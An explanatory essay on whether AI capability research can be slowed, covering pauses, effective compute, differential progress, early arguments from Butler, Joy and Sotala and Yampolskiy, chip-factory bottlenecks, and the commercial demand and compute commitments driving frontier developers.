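# Whether AI capability research can be slowed, and the social forces that drive it forward

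## What slowing AI research would mean

Slowing artificial intelligence (AI) research means deliberately reducing the rate at which AI systems become more capable. Most people who favour it fear that developers will build systems too powerful to control before anyone has worked out how to make them safe. Many who think it can't be done point to the forces behind the research. Firms want to cut costs and get more out of their data, militaries want an edge over their rivals, patients want cures, and AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors.

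Slowing AI research is taken more seriously than it was a few years ago. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that even people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea without much thought. In 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

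### Capability research and safety research

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. One example is the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another is the research that led to OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites both as advances in software, meaning they came from better methods rather than more hardware.

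Safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, and to detect and contain failures. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of AI regulation, lists interpretability and evaluation along with alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

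A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge worse than the far weaker GPT-2 because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon.

Some research advances both alignment and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on improving this method, says the work might help with alignment research and might also speed up general capabilities. Current training still has this overlap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes how Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems, write code, and be honest and harmless in the same stage of training, reinforcement learning.

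Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap. They boiled down the results of twelve ability tests into one capability score per model, then checked across chat models how closely the ranking on various safety tests followed the ranking on capability. For MT-Bench, a conversation test meant to track human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent. The ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5 percent on average. So a developer could train a bigger model, watch this "alignment" score rise, and advertise the result as safety progress. (The finding is about what the tests measure. It doesn't show that every method for aligning models also makes them more capable.)

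Safety research can also advance AI capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these unwanted effects "capabilities externalities" and suggests that safety researchers report them alongside their safety results. Anyone who wants to slow capability research but spare safety research has to distinguish the two, then check that compute set aside for safety is used for safety.

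### What capability progress is made of

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Developers often count it in operations, and supplying it requires specialised chips, data centres and electricity. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data as algorithmic progress, and data may well account for most of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of old and new public data with old and new model designs. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that data quality matters less in large models, and that the newer designs were valuable mainly because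 they made very large training runs possible.

AI research also needs skilled people and money. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

AI researchers think up ideas and write the code to test them, but they need compute to run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labour may be human or artificial. Under this formula, halving research compute alone would slow software progress by about 27 percent, and halving labour alone would slow it by about 32 percent.

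### Effective compute

A simple product ties the hardware and the methods together:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method halves the compute needed to reach some level of capability, a developer who adopts it is in the same position as one who kept the old method and bought twice as many chips. A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so it grows by the product of their growth factors.

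This example uses invented round numbers. Physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The last column of the table below shows how long the same twelvefold gain would take under various limits.

| Limit | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time for a twelvefold gain |
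| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4× | 3× | 12× | 12 months |
| Compute may only double | 2× | 3× | 6× | about 17 months |
| No growth in compute | 1× | 3× | 3× | about 27 months |
| No new methods | 4× | 1× | 4× | about 22 months |

Even a complete freeze on hardware would leave progress running at a bit under half its old speed. Algorithms contributed a similar share of past growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold from 2014 to 2023, which is about twenty doublings of physical compute and fourteen of algorithmic efficiency.

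The table treats the two factors as independent, but they probably aren't. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the inventions that appear to improve efficiency 22,000-fold at large scale may improve it only 20-fold in a training run of 10^16 operations. If so, a cap on compute would also prevent efficiency gains that appear only in bigger runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which progress depends on compute for experiments as well as for training. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, so a year's progress would take 24 months instead of the 17 in the table.

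The evidence for this dependence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments behind the scale effect stopped at 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. It also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware sets the pace. The growth factors are also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found a marked speed-up at OpenAI since early 2026.

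### Slowdown, pause, relinquishment

In a slowdown, AI capabilities continue to advance, but at a lower rate. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) formalizes the idea as a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more about the dangers. The term "pacing", which caught on in 2026, means a coordinated slowdown intended to let safety work keep up. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

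A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of AI development, and relinquishment is giving up a technology for good. Grace used "slowing down" for both and for other changes, such as shifting effort from riskier projects to safer ones. Two people who say they favour slowing AI may therefore want quite different things.

Pauses raise a problem known as overhang, in which unused compute or methods pile up and allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a developer that stops capability research for a year returns to four times the compute, which doubles the speed of research under Gan's equations. If the pause comes at the start of a stretch of development that would otherwise take 18 months, and the developer then goes back to its usual habits, the equations predict a delay of only about five months. This assumes that chips keep arriving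 during the pause. A pause that also held back chip purchases would leave the developer with less compute for catching up.

One developer, one country, or the whole world could slow down. Amodei's plan has a step for each: Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company, then developers in democracies agree on limits, then governments try to bring in authoritarian states. Acting alone is difficult because AI development may be a race, in which each developer goes faster than it would choose to if its rivals could be held back too. *Pacing the Frontier* describes its signatories' employers, and countries, as being under that kind of pressure. Agreements among rivals therefore need verification, a way to check that everyone keeps to them. Amodei's first step includes outside evaluators largely to provide it.

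Limits can also apply at different stages. A ban on releasing a model keeps it from customers but lets its developer keep using it internally. A cap on training prevents larger models but leaves researchers free to look for better methods. A limit on research itself might restrict which tools researchers use. Under one proposal that Gan analyses, they could work only with AI models at least nine months old. The choice of stage matters more now because automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train better ones, happens inside companies before any release. In Cotra and Narayanan's conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra worries most about a world in which developers use AI almost entirely for this research and outsiders feel the effects late and suddenly.

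### The distance between safety and capability

Much of the argument is about relative speed. A fast-moving technology is less alarming if the means of controlling it develop just as quickly. Amodei justifies slowing capabilities as a way to ensure that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

Suppose, hypothetically, that capability rises by 10 points a year and safety by 6, and that systems become dangerous at 30 points of capability unless safety has also reached 30. Capability gets there in three years, when safety is at 18. Slowing capability to 6 points a year would bring both to 30 in year five, and speeding safety up to 10 points a year would do so in year three. But a slowdown that halved both rates would leave the world no better prepared, because safety would still be at 18 when capability reached 30, in six years instead of three.

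Differential progress means speeding up risk-reducing work relative to risk-increasing work. The idea predates the current AI industry. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a policy of this kind, which would delay advanced AI and other risky technologies while investing in AI safety and biosafety.

How much capability research can be slowed without also slowing safety research is an open question. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. On this view, safety research needs capable models to study, so slowing capability research too early would have slowed safety research too.

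### Can it be done, would it help, and who would have to do it?

People often confuse whether AI research can be slowed with whether slowing it would help. The first question is whether laws, funding, chip supply or professional norms would change the rate of progress, and by how much. The second depends on what happens in the time gained. Gan models the danger of having a given AI system in use, which builds up month by month, separately from the danger of each step to a stronger system. Going slower adds months without changing the steps, so in Gan's model a slowdown without extra safety work makes catastrophe more likely. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

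Discussions of slowing AI research often say "we" without specifying who would have to act. Grace's example is the objection that the United States can't slow down because China would barge ahead. If that were true, China would be in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. The objection only rules out one country acting alone, so the two could still consider acting together.

The main positions, many of which answer only one of these questions, are these:

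- John von Neumann, the mathematician, doubted in 1955 that anyone could hold back only the dangerous parts of technology, since the parts are too intertwined (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the passage).
- Some people, in an argument that Grace takes from the writer Scott Alexander, expect a slowdown to restrain the careful developers and hand the lead to reckless ones.
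- Others whom Grace reports think fast progress is safer, because it makes for smoother progress or because safety work is best done just before the dangerous systems arrive.
- Arvind Narayanan, in the conversation with Cotra, holds that the need to learn from real-world use already limits the speed of AI, and that against a threat such as bioterrorism a pause would be among the least effective remedies.
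- Grace's own first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research is "a strong 'probably'".
- The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to have the means to slow automated AI development, in case they need them.
- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours slowing down and calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable.
- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and objects to letting the head of a company that is winning the race decide how fast it goes.

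## Before 2015: early arguments that AI research could not be stopped

### From Butler to Joy

"Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper by the English writer Samuel Butler, proposed destroying every machine. The letter, reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, argued that machines were evolving much as animals had, except that people did the selecting. People kept whatever made machines more useful, and more and more people spent their days tending them, so Butler expected machines to eventually hold the real power. If anyone objected that destroying them was impossible, he wrote, this only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

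Butler was probably joking, at least in part. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he called it a mistake to treat machines as living rivals and described them as extra limbs that people had given themselves. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, but told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the chapter on machines was only meant to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. Later writers made the same point about dependence in earnest. The more useful machines become, the more a society loses by giving them up, so putting off stopping makes it harder.

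Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules). Unlike bombs, the products of these technologies might copy themselves. Making a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level robots by about 2030. He rejected escape into space and defensive shields, and concluded that the only realistic option was relinquishment, or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

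Joy recognized that stopping would be difficult. Companies were developing these technologies under "financial incentives and competitive pressures", whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. He feared an arms race that would be very hard to end once it began. He also noticed that projects continue after the original reason for them is gone. Physicists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they continued after Germany surrendered.

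Compliance would also be harder to check than with nuclear weapons, because the same research would serve commercial and military purposes. Joy thought it might be possible with inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of ethics for scientists and a willingness to blow the whistle. His main evidence that nations could give up a dangerous technology was that the United States had abandoned biological weapons. He described the world as having "no plan, no control, no brakes", but he didn't think it was too late to change course, since nobody had yet tried.

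### The replies to Joy

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied within months. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead of giving them up. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also said that nanotechnology was not a single project that anyone could cancel, since people with many different aims were making things smaller. In Communications of the ACM, he added that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground and leave all the expertise with terrorists and other irresponsible people.

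Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, describes this as banning some dangerous aspects of a technology while general work on it continues. This is closer to a safety rule than to the relinquishment Joy had in mind, and it shows that Kurzweil applied "inevitable" to broad fields and left room for rules about particular uses.

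In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the futurist Max More pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, even though it is relatively easy to detect. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia".

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, argued that outlawing a technology only sends research on it to other countries. Hughes also thought biological weapons were a poor precedent for banning AI. Countries gave up the weapons but kept peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine research, whereas general AI would have no clear line between safe and dangerous work. He preferred to regulate AI as governments had regulated earlier technologies, through state agencies and global cooperation. In *Global Technology Regulation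 and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits Joy's essay with alerting many watchdog groups, including ETC, which called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

Kurzweil and Hughes make a good case that some researchers would evade a ban by moving abroad or working in secret, but a ban can still slow research. Those researchers may have less money, worse equipment and fewer colleagues, which would slow their work. The ban fails only if they work just as fast as before, or become so much more reckless that the delay isn't worth it.

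Some of Joy's critics doubted that technology was on a fixed course. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, argued that technological forecasters focused too narrowly, which made one future seem unavoidable. They thought society moderates how a technology develops, so forecasts that ignore society will exaggerate both the danger and the inevitability of the technology.

### The case in five premises

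Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published their survey in December 2014. It deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the obstacles to stopping AGI in several separate places. Put together, they come to roughly this:

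1. Employers automate work to cut costs, speed it up and improve its quality. Once a machine does a task about as well as a person, it may cost less than a salary, work longer hours and make fewer errors. The AI of 2014 often needed a redesign for each new task, so a system that could learn many tasks would make automation much more profitable.
2. Finance and warfare reward whoever reacts fastest. Trading programs act within fractions of a second, and the operators of some missile defences have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Whoever insists on human approval loses to whoever doesn't.
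3. General AI has no clear boundary for a regulator to use. Attempts to define where narrow AI ends and AGI begins have failed.
4. The first to build AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage. If one country limits its research, others may therefore have an incentive to hurry. Companies face the same temptation, since each may reason that if it doesn't take a risk, a competitor will.
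5. Nobody has ever given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI for good.

These premises support the claim that nobody can ban AI much better than they support the stronger claim that nobody can slow it. A ban on AGI fails if one capable group carries on and succeeds, but a slowdown can still work despite some cheating, as long as research slows overall.

The lack of precedent is evidence only against permanent bans. Sotala and Yampolskiy respond to the example of Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s, by noting that Japan fought in the Second World War. By that standard, a delay of three centuries is a failure, but most people who want to slow AI would be very happy with a much shorter one.

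The lack of a clear boundary between dangerous AI research and harmless computing is mainly a problem for bans, because a law has to define what it forbids. A government could still slow AI, for instance by taxing advanced chips, but it couldn't easily slow the dangerous research without slowing harmless computing as well.

The demand for cheaper work and faster reactions makes any limit expensive and unpopular, so it lends some support to both claims. But an industry with eager customers can grow slowly if it can't get enough of what it needs. The examples from finance and warfare also concern how people use AI more than how quickly they invent it. Sotala and Yampolskiy use them to explain why the owners of a cautious AI, built only to answer questions, would be tempted to let it act on its own. And traders want to be faster than each other, so a limit that slowed them all equally would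 cost each one relatively little.

The remaining argument, the advantage of being first, is a direct reason not to slow down, because if one developer held back, the others could go faster. But like the objection about China that Grace discusses, it only rules out slowing down alone.

Sotala and Yampolskiy came to a similar view. They didn't consider relinquishment viable, because it had the same problems as regulation, but worse, and had no precedent. They were still "generally supportive of regulation", though unsure which kind would work best. Countries had successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement. Their main reason for wanting regulation was the prospect of an AGI arms race, which seemed to them "one of the worst possible scenarios", though that prospect also makes regulation difficult.

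Some of the regulation Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed would have slowed research considerably. Under a treaty proposed by Grant Wilson, a body of experts would decide whether there was a reasonable level of concern about AGI or another dangerous line of research. If so, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time. Sotala and Yampolskiy didn't expect AGI regulation soon, since mainstream academics didn't see AGI as a serious threat. They also reported a worry that governments might act only after some achievement as striking as the Sputnik satellite, and that full AGI might then arrive before negotiations were finished.

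Yampolskiy has since changed his position. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that a pause was not enough and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He argued that controlling such a system would require a safety mechanism that never failed, however advanced the AI became. That is a reason to want a ban, but it doesn't affect the survey's objection that a ban wouldn't last.

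### Differential progress

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, suggested influencing the order in which technologies arrive. He defined differential technological progress as trying to hold back the implementation of dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. A decade later, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute broadened this to differential intellectual progress, which also covers science and philosophy. For AI, they wanted safety work to outpace capability work, so that safe superhuman AI would come before any other superhuman AI.

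Bostrom's definition includes holding some development back, while Muehlhauser and Salamon's goal concerns which kind of work gets ahead, and could in principle be reached by spending more on safety and leaving capability research alone. Someone who thinks AI can't be slowed can therefore still favour differential progress. John McGinnis's proposal in the survey takes roughly this position, arguing that the government should fund research into safe AGI and not try to regulate AGI development.

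An obvious objection is that nobody knows which work to speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which might make AGI more dangerous by letting it reach more machines. But if the world will end up thoroughly connected anyway, further improvements might make the networks harder to attack.

AGI research itself raises the same difficulty. It seems dangerous to pursue AGI before anyone knows which designs are safe. But Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued for investing in it early, while tools and hardware were still primitive enough to keep progress gradual. If the software came late, after years of improvement in chips, there might be enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AGIs at once. (This is the overhang problem again, in an early form.)

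The objection is strongest against sweeping judgements about whole fields and weaker against a narrow project, such as testing ways to confine an AI, which contributes fairly directly to safety.

Brian Tomasik, a writer concerned with reducing suffering, responded to a different criticism, that hoping people will choose to be careful is naive because economic competition and power politics shape the future. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), he conceded that much of the future is probably out of anyone's control. But he argued that politicians have some freedom in their decisions, and that ideas influence the voters and donors who constrain them. He pointed out that the founders of the major religions had an immense effect on history that was not inevitable.

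He also thought that caution could serve competing interests at once. In a race, each team feels pressure to build something that can win, even if it's much worse than what the team wanted. With more time, every team could expect a better result by its own standards.

This reply is convincing against the idea that competition determines everything, but it doesn't show how much difference the remaining freedom could make. Tomasik also recognized that caution could do harm if only some people adopted it. If the people pursuing breakthroughs kept up their pace while everyone else stopped to think, the cautious would be less likely to win. He wanted all parties in all countries to become more cautious.

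Tomasik was less worried than most about one country slowing down by itself. He guessed that if the United States slowed its technology and China did not, the global benefit of slower progress would far outweigh the drawback of China gaining influence, because most civilian technology spreads across borders anyway and a slower United States, which tends to set the pace in military technology, would put less pressure on other countries. This conflicts with the concern in the survey that restraint in one country would spur the rest. Both positions rest on guesses about what kind of rival the leading country would have. A rival that mainly wants to keep up can slow down when the leader does, while one that wants to be first to AGI for its own sake will see a chance to get ahead.

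### Chip factories as a weak point

Most of these arguments were about ideas, which Joy had said nobody could put back in a box. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, looked instead at the factories that make computer chips. Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, which the survey cites, is about slowing the regular and rapid improvement of chips over several decades, known as Moore's law. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and by 2012 only five could make the most advanced chips. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. It can use 60 megawatts of power and needs special construction, so it would be hard to hide.

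Many people took the steadiness of Moore's law as a sign that nobody could stop it. Branwen replied that in 60 years nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised chip research, and the main producing countries had been at peace. The trend's steadiness under those conditions is little evidence of how it would hold up under opposition.

Accidents provided some evidence. In 2010, a power fault lasting about 0.07 seconds at one Toshiba factory cut the world's output of a common type of memory chip by 7.5 percent for the quarter. The 2011 floods in Thailand are more interesting because they help test whether an industry catches up after a setback. They hit the centre of a region that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. The storage company Backblaze's cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its pre-flood level, and prices then fell more slowly than they had before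 the floods. Branwen had expected the old rate of improvement to resume, but even that was too optimistic. However, hard drives aren't processors, and the industry was merging into three manufacturers at the time, which may explain much of the slower decline.

Branwen thought that only a state or a coalition of states could slow Moore's law this way, and set aside whether they should, noting that "any delay in economic growth also kills". The essay was more about brain emulation (copying a human brain into software) than about AGI designed from scratch. Emulation would certainly need enormous computing power, but AGI might run on much less if its algorithm were clever enough. AI has since proved to depend heavily on computing power, so the argument applies to it better than Branwen could have known.

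In a later survey, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger counted around 200 chip factories and agreed that closing them might slow AI drastically, but thought that enough computers to create AI probably already existed. Developers have since spent tens of billions of dollars on new hardware, so the old stock evidently wasn't enough for their plans. Still, if the factories closed, better algorithms could get more out of the remaining chips.

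The programmer Anthony Berglas had gone further than Branwen. He expected computers as powerful as human brains very soon, and to prevent AGI altogether he proposed stopping AGI research, making new processors less powerful and destroying existing ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote to their survey that he had since given up on the idea and believed nobody could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They do not give his reasons. Slowing the supply of new processors would require much less of governments than destroying computers people already own, but the countries best placed to do it also profit from the chip factories.

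## From 2012: cost-cutting and business analytics as sources of demand

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected employers to automate work because machines would be cheaper than people. But in the years before their survey, much of the money for new corporate AI laboratories came from advertising, where companies wanted AI to make better predictions.

### Prediction pays for the first large laboratories

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple calculations. Google hired all three the next year by buying their company. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build general AI. At the time, Google and Facebook each earned about 90% of their revenue from advertising.

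Predicting clicks more accurately directly increases an advertising company's income. If a website charges advertisers per click, its expected income from showing an ad once is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.00 and has a 2 percent chance of a click, while another bids $0.60 and has a 4 percent chance. The ads are worth 2.0 and 2.4 cents. If a model estimates the second chance at only 3 percent, the website will value that ad at 1.8 cents and show the less valuable ad instead. Over a billion such choices, the mistake costs the website $4 million.

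Recommendation systems work in much the same way, with purchases or viewing time in place of clicks. A bank loses money if it lets a fraudulent payment through and annoys a customer if it blocks a legitimate one. Criminals also change their methods, so a fraud model that isn't updated becomes less accurate. Traders profit from predicting prices slightly better or sooner than others. High-Flyer, a Chinese fund that trades by algorithm, later founded and financed DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers.

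This demand explains where the money came from better than it explains how the laboratories used it. DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go was not used to sell advertisements, and Google's researchers were working on translation when they designed the transformer in 2017. Google could afford research that had no foreseeable product, and it could probably have run its advertising business with much less research.

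### From narrow tools to general models

As narrow programs take over the tasks that suit them, the remaining work makes up a growing share of the economy. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected this to keep raising the reward for developing more general systems.

Developers now sell such models directly to businesses, usually charging by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. According to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. About 80 percent came from business customers who pay for what they use. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

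For every dollar that customers paid, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on computing for research. When a firm finds that a model does some of its work for less money, it buys tokens. The developer spends much of that income on training a better model, which can do more of the firm's work, so the firm buys more tokens. Investors can supply the money instead of customers for a while, as they do at OpenAI.

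Most of the demand comes from programmers. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for American businesses, tracks what its customers spend on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

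### What a firm saves on one task

Suppose a programming task takes a developer two hours. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of software developers at about $133,000 a year in May 2024, or $64 an hour, so the task costs $128 in wages. The AI prices and success rates below come from a coding test by the data company Databricks, which Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), a machine-written French summary, relays. Assume that checking the result takes 15 minutes and that the developer redoes every failed task from scratch:

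cost with AI = AI fee + checking + (failure rate × wage cost)

| Model | Success rate | AI fee | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89% | $0.05 | $16.00 | $14.08 | $30.13 | $97.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | $1.62 | $16.00 | $14.08 | $31.70 | $96.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96% | $7.47 | $16.00 | $5.12 | $28.59 | $99.41 |

Even the cheapest model saves more than three-quarters of the wage cost. Fable 5.1 fails much less often but saves only $1.54 more. On a task shorter than about an hour and 40 minutes, it would save no more than the cheapest model, because its higher fee would exceed what it saves by avoiding failures.

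Uncaught mistakes make the better model more valuable. If one failure in ten gets past the checker and costs an extra $1,000, the average saving falls by $11 with Luna and by $4 with Fable, and Fable's advantage grows to $8.54. In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan explains that tools that write research reports had become more useful than agents that shop because errors in a report cost less than bad purchases.

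Even a free model that never failed and needed no checking would add only about $30 to Luna's saving on this task. Better models could save much more on harder tasks. For example, on an eight-hour task that costs $512 in wages and needs an hour of checking, a model that succeeds one time in ten loses the firm money, because the checking costs more than the occasional success saves. One that succeeds eight times in ten saves about $345, before its fee. A firm therefore has a strong reason to want better models for work it hasn't yet automated, but only a modest reason to replace the models it already uses.

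### Money that needs future progress

Developers also spend money they haven't earned yet. Data centres take years to build, so developers must order computing power long before they know how many customers they will have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the bottom tenth of the outcomes it considers possible.

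Even so, Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by the news site The Information cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). A confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave a similar figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, largely in deals that Anthropic can't cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and roughly half is due after 2030.

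Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it needs the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion in such commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone, though Anthropic pays only as they deliver. Anthropic's own customers have promised it far less. Kahn puts their firm commitments at about $10.8 billion in June, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

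Here is how the two largest independent developers stood in the third quarter of 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 45% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of 11% of revenue |
| Stock-market listing | put off until 2027 | November 2026 |

The Anthropic figures come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue and its plans for a listing. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports the loss, which was up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. On these figures, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in. The Chinese finance site 金融界 notes in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) that the loss excludes $2.6 billion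 of stock-based pay.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion over a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion that falls due, and it also has to pay salaries and other bills. It therefore needs to grow or draw on investors' money. In its prospectus, Anthropic writes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

Investors have priced in the growth too. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, had raised in June. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day, about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic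 shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors who buy at that price are counting on far larger profits later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that this capital "bets on speed" and won't let the companies slow down.

That overstates what the contracts require. Anthropic owes money, but it can earn money by using its computing power to serve more customers with its existing models. Mowshowitz also expects a special class of share to leave the founders largely in charge indefinitely, which would give other shareholders little power to insist on speed. The debts still make a slowdown risky if sales of existing models stop growing.

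### Whether demand makes a slowdown impossible

Firms can strongly want AI without needing newer models. Existing models are already profitable to sell. In the first half of 2026, serving tokens cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, less than it spent on research.

Most firms are also slow to use what they can already buy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electricity, one of their examples, did little for factories until owners redesigned their buildings and production around it, which took decades. If firms need years to adapt to current models, a year's delay in the next ones would do them little harm.

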